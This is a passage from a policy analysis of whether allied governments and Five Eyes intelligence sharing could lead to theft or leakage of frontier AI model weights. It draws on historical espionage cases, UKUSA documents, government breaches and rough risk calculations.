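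Country B regarded making its own weapons as vital to its security, but its home market was too small to pay for developing them. Stolen American designs gave it advanced weapons without the research costs, and made those weapons easier to export. A government that wants its own AI industry but cannot afford to train a frontier model might seek stolen weights for similar reasons. Selling a copied model would be harder than selling weapons, though, because a company offering it to the public would have to explain where it came from, and the original developer could compare the two models' answers. An intelligence service could avoid that problem by keeping the copy for its own use.

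The allies in Cooper's account did not all behave like Country B. Country C's intelligence service helped its defence industry less actively, and Country D had no official foreign intelligence service and relied on private companies. Officials had no indication that Country E's service had targeted the United States. Even the best evidence that allies steal technology therefore does not support that conclusion about allies in general.

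Pollard's case is the best proven and has the least to do with companies. He was a civilian intelligence analyst for the US Navy who passed classified documents to Israel until his arrest in 1985. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence and was paroled after 30 years. Israel at first called the operation unauthorised, then acknowledged in 1998 that he had been its agent. Cooper describes an operation that sounds much like Pollard's, in which Country A paid a US government employee for military intelligence documents. Country A ran it through its organisation for collecting scientific and technical information, so the same office sought both military secrets and technology.

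Israel has close military ties with the United States but belongs to neither NATO nor Five Eyes, so Pollard's case is not evidence about the intentions of a NATO member such as Norway. The method carries over better to other allies, because an ally that recruits someone with legitimate access may not need to break through the network's defences.

Most of this evidence is more than 30 years old. The *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1998) found that some traditional allies were still seeking American trade secrets after Congress outlawed economic espionage in 1996. But what a government's predecessors did in the 1980s is weak evidence of its present policy.

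None of these operations involved AI weights. Public accusations about frontier AI are mainly against China and often concern distillation, training one model on another's answers without taking its weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House blames "foreign entities, principally based in China" for distilling American models on an industrial scale. That wording doesn't exclude entities based elsewhere, but the quoted passage names no ally. The argument about allies therefore relies on analogy with older cases, not on a documented attempt to take weights.

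Nor would a lack of accusations be very reassuring. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% belief that some ally has tried, and thinks that the public would hear about one attempt in five. If it hears nothing, its belief should fall only to:

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 0.08, or 8%

The inputs are guesses, but one in five may even be too high. Belgian investigators had copies of the malware and still needed a leak from another country to identify GCHQ with confidence.

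### Why an ally might hold back

An ally that stole from an American company would risk its relationship with Washington. Norway and Britain both rely on the United States for much of their defence, and Britain also belongs to Five Eyes, whose members have an understanding that they do not spy on one another. Belgium had no comparable leverage over Britain.

The Belgacom investigation shows how strongly such dependence can influence a government. Belgian officials discussed asking Snowden to testify, but a senior prosecutor rejected the idea because it would do too much diplomatic damage. Belgium needed American help against terrorism and did not want to upset Washington, according to The Intercept. Belgium was the victim in that case, but the same kind of dependence would also restrain Britain or Norway from stealing American weights.

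Dependence on an ally does not always deter spying on it. Israel relied on American military aid but still ran Jonathan Pollard as a spy, and both the alliance and the aid survived. Intelligence services also have to weigh the consequences of exposure by its likelihood, which they may underestimate. GCHQ required its hacking to be "U.K. deniable", but lost that deniability when Snowden leaked the documents.

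An ally that can buy or test a model also has less to gain from stealing it. One way to put the choice is that a service has reason to try when:

Chance of success × (value of a copy − value of lawful access) > cost of the operation + chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a copy of a model's weights is worth 100 units to an allied intelligence service, and lawful access to the model is worth 80. If the service already has lawful access and a theft has a 20% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.2 × 20, or 4 units. If the operation uses 2 units of resources and carries a 10% chance of an exposure that would do 80 units of damage, the expected loss is 10 units, which exceeds the gain, so stealing would be a poor choice. If the service loses lawful access, the expected gain rises to 20 units and stealing becomes worthwhile. The numbers are made up, but losing lawful access would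 make theft more attractive with other numbers too.

Lawful access to a model is probably worth slightly less than a copy of its weights. An intelligence service looking for flaws in Russian software may not want OpenAI to see its questions, and OpenAI could suspend the service's account. AISI's testing also does not automatically give GCHQ a model to use in its operations. Lawful access can also make theft easier, because people who work together on tests learn who holds which keys. Cooper reported that Country D's employees had been quite successful at exploiting Americans who had access to classified or proprietary information.

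The United States already shared intelligence with Israel when Pollard spied for it, and his defenders argued that he passed on material Washington was wrongly withholding. On their account, partial access left Israel with a reason to spy for the rest. A developer that gives an ally a weaker version of its model might similarly give the ally a reason to steal the stronger one, although the ally would risk losing the access it had.

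In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's most advanced model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models, according to CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. His reported complaint was about dependence, not theft. A country in Canada's position could buy from another supplier, use an open model or pay for its own, and for most purposes these are better choices than espionage.

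They are less adequate for a government that needs the newest model immediately, for instance because it expects attackers to use a comparable model against its hospitals before its own defenders have anything as good. That government might even regard taking a copy as self-defence. A US ban on access would also leave it with less to lose, because Washington could no longer threaten to withdraw access.

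A general ban would affect many allies at once. If it raised the yearly chance of an attempt from 2% to 5% for each of ten services, the chance that at least one would try in a given year would rise from 18% to 40%.

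## Five Eyes sharing as a safeguard and as a route

A developer has more reason to trust Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand than other allies, because their intelligence services exchange secrets with American ones every day and so can lawfully get much of what they need. But if one member obtained a model, that member could share it with the other four through the same exchange. How likely that is depends on what the members have promised each other, and the public knows those promises mostly from documents about 70 years old.

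### What the members exchange

The Five Eyes partnership began on 5 March 1946, when Britain and the United States signed an agreement to continue their wartime cooperation on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals), according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. They extended the agreement, now called UKUSA, to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the agency's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

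The current terms of the UKUSA Agreement are secret. One of the more detailed early texts is in NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955). That file also contains an October 1956 redraft of the whole agreement, which NSA and GCHQ negotiators had informally approved.

| Subject | Rule in the 1956 redraft |
| --- | --- |
| Intercepted messages and analysis | Each side sends the other everything without waiting for a request, unless both agree to an exception |
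| Methods and techniques | Each side shares them, but may withhold some if it tells the other roughly what it is holding back |
| Devices | The agencies arrange each transfer separately, as a gift, loan, sale or rental, and the recipient may owe royalties |
| Outsiders | Neither side works with third parties on communications intelligence without the other's agreement |
| Commercial use | Neither side gives the intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially without the other's consent |
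| Leaving | Either side can end the agreement at any time by giving notice |

Model weights resemble a device more than an intercepted message, since whoever holds them can use them to do further work. On that reading, a member that obtained a model would not automatically have to hand over a copy, though it might have to describe the techniques it used the model for. The royalty clause also allows that a private owner may have rights in the technology. But the negotiators were thinking of 1950s interception and codebreaking equipment, which limits the comparison.

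The rule on outsiders is an early form of the third-party rule, under which a service may not pass on material without the consent of the service that produced it. In the redraft, third parties were all people and authorities outside the United States and the Commonwealth, so those of Norway and France counted. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not count as third parties, but Britain and the United States still promised not to give them each other's intelligence without consent, except where the two had agreed otherwise. A British–American arrangement of 1950, published by the US State Department, set a similar consent rule for classified military information. Each government could still give information that was solely its own to any country.

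The members also follow common handling rules. The regulations in NSA (1946) required each side to show the other its security rules before issuing them. A later version, also released by the NSA, made the shared standards a minimum. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to accept the handling rules without reservation before Britain would work with them. Today the members broadly recognise one another's security clearances, although each country vets its own staff.

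### Whether members may spy on one another

Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes the 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain as a secret deal not to spy on one another. The 13 paragraphs of the 1956 redraft contain no such promise. They cover the exchange of intelligence from "foreign communications", and the definitions exclude the United States and the Commonwealth from the term "foreign country". The agreed exchange therefore largely excludes American and British communications, but those paragraphs don't stop either side from collecting them. A promise not to spy could be in the parts of the appendices that the NSA blacked out before release, which include part of the definition of foreign communications, or in a later document.

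The evidence for an informal understanding is better. In 2013 The Guardian published extracts from a draft 2005 NSA directive that Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the draft, Britain and the United States had a common understanding that neither would target the other's people, but each reserved the right to do so alone when its national interest required it. The draft also allowed for cases in which the NSA would not tell its partner. The NSA may never have adopted the directive. Akarinohon's *Five Eyes*, an encyclopedia entry and so a weaker source, adds that the leaks of the 2010s showed members spying on one another's citizens and sharing the results. The members maintain that they did so legally.

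So the understanding seems to be real, but it is more a custom than a binding agreement. The redraft provides no court or penalty, and the exception in the leaked draft is extremely broad. It is also doubtful that the understanding covers model weights. UKUSA concerned communications intelligence, and copying a file from an American company's server in London might not count as intercepting anyone's communications. A developer that relied on the understanding would be relying on terms it has never seen, which the two governments could change without telling it.

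### Why a member might not steal

The practical arrangements are more reassuring than the promise. Under the appendices to UKUSA, GCHQ and the NSA tell each other about their activities, priorities and facilities, including planned ones. Each also hosts the other's liaison officers, who normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the agency that produce communications intelligence. If GCHQ stole an American model and used it for codebreaking, it would have to hide the model from American colleagues in its own building or explain where it came from. It could hide the model, since liaison officers may not enter areas holding material the host does not exchange. But it would risk what is probably its most valuable source of intelligence, and many British staff would have to keep the secret from people they work with every day.

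Belgacom and Gemalto, two of the companies that The Intercept named as GCHQ targets, are from outside the Five Eyes countries. This is some evidence that GCHQ does not target companies in member countries, but not strong evidence, because a successful operation against an American company would probably still be secret.

A Five Eyes member may also have little need for its own copy of the weights. If GCHQ wants to know whether a Russian router has an exploitable flaw, the NSA could ask a model and send GCHQ the answer, much as it sends a translated message without sending the equipment that intercepted it. GCHQ would get most of the benefit without receiving the weights. This would work less well for questions that Britain does not want the United States to see.

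### How a copy could spread

The Five Eyes members have exchanged intelligence reports for eighty years, but this provides only limited evidence about how safely they would exchange model weights. A report contains fixed information that usually becomes less useful as events move on. Leaking a report on Russian submarines reveals its contents and perhaps a clue to its source. Anyone who has a model's weights, including someone who receives them through a leak, can keep using the model to answer new questions, including ones that the service that supplied it would not have wanted anyone to ask.

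The number of people involved matters too. Suppose 100 people in one service can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. If all five services hold copies on the same terms, 500 people can reach them. The yearly chance of at least one leak rises from about 1% to about 5%:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 0.010, or 1%

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.049, or 5%

The inputs are guesses, and insiders differ a great deal. But on these assumptions, one service that gives 500 people access carries the same risk as five that give 100 each. A developer negotiating with GCHQ might do better to ask how many people could copy the file, and not only which countries they work for.

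The third-party rule offers developers less protection than it seems to, because it protects the government that produced the material. If Anthropic let the NSA hold a copy of a model, and the NSA wanted to lend it to GCHQ, the rule would give Anthropic no say. To prevent the loan, Anthropic would need a contract or a law that forbade it. If GCHQ copied the weights from a server in London, it might regard itself as the producer. Under the 1956 redraft, it would still need American agreement before sharing communications intelligence with a third party, but the US government would make that decision, and the developer might never hear about it.

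Outside checks are hard to arrange for the same reason. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes the third-party rule as an obstacle to oversight and accountability. A watchdog in one member country may be unable to see material from another without that country's consent. If intelligence services shared a model under this rule, a parliamentary committee in London might have as much trouble tracing it as the developer would.

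None of these arrangements gives a developer grounds to trust Norway or the EU states. The NSA works with many countries outside the five as individual third-party partners, and Electrospaces (2014) includes a map of them. These partners may receive a good deal of intelligence on subjects of common interest, but they have no claim to the routine exchange that UKUSA set up. A developer choosing between data centres in London and Oslo can therefore count the Five Eyes relationship in London's favour, but not for much, because the relationship was built to control secrets that governments produce, and the weights belong to a company.

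### Access to frontier models in 2026

The members have issued several joint statements on AI this year, most of them about access, testing or defence. The heads of their main cyber and security agencies signed June's three-page warning about AI-assisted hacking, according to The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* reports that they advised organisations to invest in defences, replace or patch old systems and limit who can reach critical ones. The advice is useful to a hospital, but it doesn't help a developer decide how far to trust the agencies that wrote it.

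The five countries' interior and security ministers went further when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny and compared lessons from national exercises on AI emergencies. The communiqué does not mention weights. It uses "state threat actors" for states that threaten the five countries' democracies and sovereignty, and clearly does not mean the five countries themselves.

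The ministers also reaffirmed that lawful access to data is essential for investigating serious crimes, and promised to work with industry to maintain it. They were discussing private communications, not AI models, but a developer that encrypts its weights so that no data centre operator can hand them over uses the kind of design these governments have often found inconvenient.

Some of the cooperation is bilateral. On 25 May, Britain and Australia agreed that their AI institutes would share information on frontier capabilities, testing methods and research findings, and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. AISI could therefore pass what it learns about an American model to the Australian government without transferring any weights. A developer that gives AISI access should ask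 what the institute may pass on, and whether visiting Australian staff could use the developer's systems.

The US order in June that stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 tested whether Five Eyes membership would protect an ally's access. Press accounts of the order mention no exemption for the alliance, and British and Australian officials are foreign nationals. US intelligence agencies had early access to both models, and Anthropic employees were working with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way*, a law firm's blog post, reports that the Australian government had received access to the predecessor of Mythos 5 only a week before the order.

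In this episode, the NSA's early access did not give its partners the models, as far as anyone has reported, which weakens the fear that a model will spread through the partnership. But the partners also learned that Washington could cut off lawful access at short notice. That weakens the hope that the partnership makes theft unnecessary.

### When partners stop sharing

In *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, Bertrand (2025) reported on 11 November that Britain had, more than a month earlier, stopped sharing intelligence with the United States on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, and for years it had helped the US Coast Guard find such boats. The Coast Guard stopped them, seized the drugs and detained the crews. In September the US military began destroying the boats instead.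 British officials believed that the strikes, which had killed 76 people by the time of the report, were illegal, and they did not want to help select targets.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and the British embassy, the Pentagon and the White House did not respond to requests for comment. But Downing Street did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Bertrand reports that Canada chose a narrower limit. It planned to keep working with the Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes.

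A government may have legal as well as political reasons for such limits. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* treats ending support for the strikes as a duty under international law, and reports that several states had cut back their sharing. If that duty exists, a government may have to end its support even if it wants to please its partner.

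The Dutch limits were less specific. In October 2025 the heads of the country's civilian and military intelligence services said they had become more selective about what they told Washington. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democratic members of Congress writing to the US director of national intelligence, quote the military service's head as saying, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." His civilian counterpart said the services had to be alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. According to the letter, the cuts included intelligence on Russia, which both countries regard as a threat. Himes and Castro are critics of the administration, but the Dutch officials made their statements in public.

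Peter Reesink, the Dutch military intelligence chief, said in April 2026 that the Netherlands' relationship with the United States was still strong, according to The Straits Times' *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*. He also described a push among European services to cooperate more closely and depend less on "unpredictable" politics in Washington. European Pravda's *В Нидерландах хотят более тесного обмена разведданными между европейскими странами* (2026) reported that the incoming Dutch coalition had already proposed a European equivalent of the Five Eyes in January. The Dutch services were considering closer cooperation with Britain, Poland, France, Germany and the Nordic countries. If such a group forms, Britain could belong to two intelligence-sharing groups, and an American developer with weights in London would have to consider both.

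The British case is the better test of the Five Eyes, since the Netherlands was never a member. Despite nearly 80 years of routine exchange, Britain stopped sharing intelligence on one subject within weeks of a change in how Washington used the information. It treated its closest ally as a possible misuser of that intelligence while apparently continuing to trust it with the rest. A developer can likewise name Britain as a threat actor for weights held in London without regarding it as hostile or refusing to let AISI test its models.

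Britain could impose its limit because the United States depended on new reports. Sightings of boats go out of date within days, so withholding the next one has an immediate effect. If the NSA gave GCHQ a set of weights and later objected to how GCHQ used them, the NSA could withhold the next version, but GCHQ could keep using the old one for as long as it was useful. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and answers GCHQ's requests keeps the kind of control that Britain had over its reports.

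## How well governments protect the copies they hold

An ally that keeps every promise it makes about a model can still have the weights stolen, so a threat model written to protect the public has to include even friendly allies that hold a copy. If Norway's defence ministry held one, for example, a Russian intelligence service might copy it from the ministry's server, and the added risk would depend on how well the ministry guarded it.

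### What each extra copy adds

Call the yearly chance of theft p₁ for the first copy, p₂ for the second, and so on up to pₙ. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The product is the chance that every copy stays secure for the whole year. Suppose the developer's own copy carries a 5% risk and each allied government's copy a 20% risk.

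| Who holds a copy | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | 1 − 0.95 | 5% |
| The developer and one ally | 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 | 24% |
| The developer and two allies | 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 | 39% |

With two allied copies in existence, improving the developer's own security would barely reduce the total risk. Halving the developer's risk to 2.5% would lower the total only from 39% to 38%.

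These inputs are made up, and the result depends heavily on the 20% risk assumed for the ally. If the ally guards its copy as well as the developer does, the total risk rises from 5% to about 10%. If the ally's risk is only 1%, the total rises to about 6%. An extra copy always adds some risk, but it adds a lot only if the ally guards it badly.

The assumption of independence fails if, for instance, the developer and both allies use the same flawed remote-access software. If each copy's yearly risk stays the same, the overlap lowers the chance of losing at least one, because more of the thefts fall in the same years. At the extreme, if both allies lost their copies in the same years and the developer lost its copy only in those years, the total would be 20%. But a shared supplier can also raise each copy's risk, because attackers have more to gain from studying it.

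A single determined attacker has a similar effect. Suppose the only likely thief is one Chinese service, which has a 50% chance of trying in a given year. If it tries, it has a 10% chance of success against the developer and a 40% chance against each ally. Each copy then carries the same yearly risk as before, but the total is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.34, or 34%

In a year when the service does try to steal a copy, the risk of theft is 68%. If it has enough people for only one operation, it will target an ally, and the total risk will be 20% whether one ally holds a copy or two do. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate how much risk later copies add, but the first badly guarded copy accounts for most of the risk in every version of the calculation.

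### What governments have lost

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. The following April it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the NHS trusts in England. The NotPetya attack used the same tool in June, and Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an estimate of $10 billion in damage.

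The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. A secret American tool had therefore helped two American adversaries and harmed a close ally's hospitals within three months of its release. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

Part of this story does not apply to weights. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of the same family of tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an attack the group had observed. An intelligence service has to send a hacking tool to the target's machine, where the target may capture it, but it can use a model to write such a tool without the weights leaving its own server.

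The CIA's Vault 7 leak is a closer match. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. A CIA task force reviewed the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of its report in 2020. The task force estimated that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The one-terabyte example model from earlier falls within that range.

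The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives. The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The task force thought that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the CIA might still not have known. The network Schulte worked on had no internet connection, but that did not stop an employee who could copy files.

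The US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the records of federal background checks, had much more ordinary systems. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had copied records on about 22 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, which denied it. A House committee's investigators concluded in 2016 that the office had failed to act on years of warnings from its own inspector general. A civilian ministry that wanted an AI model for office work might resemble this agency more than the NSA. The stolen files also make insiders easier to recruit, because a background check lists a person's debts, relatives and foreign contacts.

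These three losses were American. Part of the case against allied copies is that if the NSA and the CIA could not protect their tools, a smaller service with less money may not do better. But a smaller service also has fewer employees who could walk out with a drive, and it probably attracts fewer attackers.

Allied governments have had breaches of their own:

- **Norway, 2023.** Intruders used an unknown flaw in software from Ivanti, an American company, to enter a platform that 12 ministries shared. The prime minister's office and the defence, foreign and justice ministries used a different platform and escaped.
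- **The Netherlands, 2023.** Chinese state hackers entered a defence ministry research network through a Fortinet device. Dutch intelligence disclosed this in February 2024 and said the damage was limited because the network had fewer than 50 users and no link to the ministry's main systems.
- **Britain, 2024.** Intruders reached a contractor's payroll system that held the names and bank details of about 270,000 current and former members of the armed forces.
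- **Japan, 2020.** Chinese military hackers got into classified defence networks, according to a Washington Post report of August 2023 based on unnamed officials. Japan said it could not confirm that any information had leaked.

In the Norwegian, Dutch and British cases, intruders reached systems that would be unsuitable for storing a frontier model. The Japanese report is much more worrying because it concerns the kind of network a government would use to store one, but it is also the least certain of the four. The Norwegian and Dutch cases also show the shared-supplier problem, because they involved Ivanti and Fortinet products, which governments and companies around the world buy. Dutch intelligence later found that the campaign against Fortinet devices had reached at least 20,000 worldwide.

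Weights have leaked from recipients too, although the known cases do not involve governments. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's network. Two cases are too few to estimate how often leaks happen, but they suggest that sharing copies is risky even when the recipients have no hostile plans.

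### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic precedent

The United States once lost one of its most valuable secrets, how to build an atomic bomb, through an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and became a British subject in 1942. By then he was working on Britain's atomic bomb project and passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined the British and American atomic bomb projects. Fuchs arrived in New York with the British mission that December and moved to Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, in August 1944. There he worked on implosion, the method used to set off a plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a detailed description of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had relied on British assurances about the mission's members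 and later complained about having done so.

President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of atomic secrets with all foreign countries, including Britain, on 1 August 1946. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, so America did not cut Britain off because of him, though people sometimes tell the story that way.

Congress passed the Act largely because it wanted civilian control of atomic energy and hoped to keep the American monopoly. Most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement, and Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the agreement. In March 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, British police arrested another British spy, Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked in Canada. The affair strengthened support for strict secrecy.

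The cut-off did not stop Fuchs, who had already handed over his most valuable material. In 1946 he returned to Britain to lead theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's new atomic research centre. Britain responded to America's refusal to share its secrets by deciding in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The British programme created a second set of secrets, and Fuchs, a Soviet spy, worked near the centre of it.

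Fuchs was not identified until 1949, with help from American codebreakers working on old Soviet messages. The American and British governments were then discussing closer atomic cooperation, and his arrest in February 1950 helped to end those talks. They restored full cooperation only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The break had begun before Fuchs was exposed, but his case helps explain why it lasted so long.

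In 1958 Congress also limited the sharing of nuclear weapon designs to allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified. The rule makes some sense for security, because a spy could already steal much of the same knowledge from an ally that had its own bomb. An AI developer could similarly reason that a copy adds less risk in a country that already has a comparable model, though few American allies have one today.

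The precedent gives reasons both for and against trusting allies with weights. Fuchs passed through a gap between two countries' vetting systems, and the Five Eyes members still broadly accept one another's clearances. But keeping the British out would have removed only one of at least three spies, because Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, were American.

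Stolen weights would also be useful sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union needed plutonium and a large industry to use what Fuchs gave it, and tested its first bomb four years later. Someone with a copy of a model needs a few dozen chips at most to start running it.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos also has the best-documented government-held copy of a frontier model, and that copy is the basis for a serious reply to the extra-copies argument. A government can keep weights on a classified network with no outside connection, which may be safer than keeping them on machines that serve customers over the internet, as a developer must.

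In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory said the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network, where its researchers would share it with those from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By 28 August, Venado was running o3 on that network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), a model OpenAI had released to the public only that April. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) confirmed the deployment without naming the model.

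Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory explained in these announcements how the weights got there. The only account is in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by a reporter who visited in January 2026. He writes that OpenAI brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, in May 2025.

Vox reports that Venado moved to the classified network in August. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published on 1 May, described the move as under way. If Vox is right about both the date of the move and when the weights arrived, the weights were on Venado for about three months before it joined the classified network. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the wider internet, so the weights were not necessarily exposed to ordinary hackers during that time.

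Isolating the network prevents the easiest kind of theft, which is copying a terabyte of weights over the internet. A hacker in Beijing would need an insider or a device that somebody carries in and out. Scientists at three laboratories can use the model from their desks without permission to copy the file, and that permission may be limited to a small group of administrators.

OpenAI gave up its usual technical means of seeing what users do, so, as with any government-held copy, it relies on what the laboratory reports. It still has some influence under the agreement, because its researchers with security clearances advise on safety and the company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases".

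Isolated networks can still be breached. In 2008 an infected flash drive at an American base in the Middle East spread malware to the US military's classified systems, and the Pentagon blamed a foreign intelligence service. The CIA's loss in 2016 shows that an employee can breach an isolated network without malware. Isolation is therefore a good defence against outsiders, but it makes choosing staff and controlling drives much more important.

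The 5% and 20% in the earlier calculation could easily be reversed for a copy like the one on Venado. The government's copy would then be the safer one, but it would still add to the total risk because OpenAI kept its own copies.

### Closed models on allied hardware

Venado belongs to the American government, but allied governments are buying similarly isolated systems, mostly from Google. Google Distributed Cloud can run air-gapped in a customer's building, with no connection to the internet or to Google.

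| Customer | Contract announced | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Ministry of Defence | September 2025 | Air-gapped cloud in Britain, to include Google's AI and machine learning tools |
| NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre | November 2025 | Air-gapped cloud for classified work, with unspecified AI capabilities |
| German armed forces | 2025 | Two separate air-gapped clouds in their own data centres, due by the end of 2027 |
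| Australian Department of Defence | December 2025 | A standing offer for air-gapped cloud services |

Google Cloud (2025) announced the British and NATO contracts in separate releases. The German details come from heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*, and the completion date comes from Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced its own agreement.

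This evidence shows that NATO, German and British bodies are buying isolated systems that could run a closed frontier model, but it does not establish that one is already running on such hardware for any of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first closed frontier model offered for customers' own hardware, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, which noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not then offer their latest models this way. OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos was an exception.

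Google later made Gemini generally available on its distributed cloud. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists early users including three Singaporean government bodies and a Japanese telecoms company, but no NATO, German or British organisation. Singapore has close military ties with the United States but no mutual defence treaty, so one of the clearest foreign examples is not a formal US ally.

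Some of the missing information may be secret. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) is a Stanford survey of what American companies sell to governments that want more control over their AI. It notes that many air-gapped systems are classified, including one that Amazon built for British intelligence agencies. A closed model could be running on that system without any public sign of it.

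It is even harder to establish who holds the encryption keys. Google promises NATO and the German armed forces control over their own data, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service in which customers keep keys that Microsoft cannot reach. Those keys protect the customer's files from the supplier, but the weights need protection from the customer and from anyone who breaks into the customer's building. A contract can assign the keys to the files and the keys to the weights differently.

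Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* covers a related product, the version that stays connected to Google. It recommends confidential computing to protect both the weights and the customer's prompts while the model runs. An unsigned article, *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, claims that even a customer with physical possession of the machine cannot extract the weights. The article is weak evidence because it appears to rely on a supplier with an interest in selling the machines.

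The added risk depends heavily on who can unlock the weights. If only Google can, a thief who copies the disks in a German data centre gets an encrypted file, and the added risk may be small. If the German administrators can unlock them, the thief needs to compromise only one administrator.

German politicians, including Roderich Kiesewetter and Konstantin von Notz, warned instead about dependence on Google under the contract, and critics feared that it would leave Germany open to political blackmail, according to heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*. Meinhardt and colleagues report similar fears of an American "kill switch" in European defence systems, and doubts about how isolated some of these systems really are.

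A developer worried about theft would want a kill switch, but anything that lets Google reach the machine from outside also gives an attacker a possible way in. In *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, Google says its German product has no connection to any external network and can in principle run without updates. The isolation would block a remote thief, but known flaws would stay in the software until somebody brought in the fixes by hand.

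### Whether allied copies are weaker

The evidence does not show that allied governments guard secrets worse than American companies or the American government. The largest documented losses are American, partly because the United States has more secrets and more people with access to them. Those losses include copies of an ally's secrets. A British official told the High Court in 2013 that Edward Snowden had taken about 58,000 secret British intelligence documents along with the American ones.

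Comparing governments with developers is also hard. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed the theft of its best closed weights, but these companies have held such valuable files for only a few years, and the CIA's experience shows how long a theft can go unnoticed.

A developer that assumes a 20% risk for Norway and 5% for itself is therefore guessing, and is likely to guess in its own favour. It could instead ask the Norwegian defence ministry to show that its server room meets the same RAND security level as the developer's own. If the ministry can do so, its copy still adds risk, but no more than another of the developer's own data centres would. If the ministry refuses to let anyone check, the developer has a good reason not to send the weights, even if it trusts Norway's intentions.

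## Political change after access has been granted

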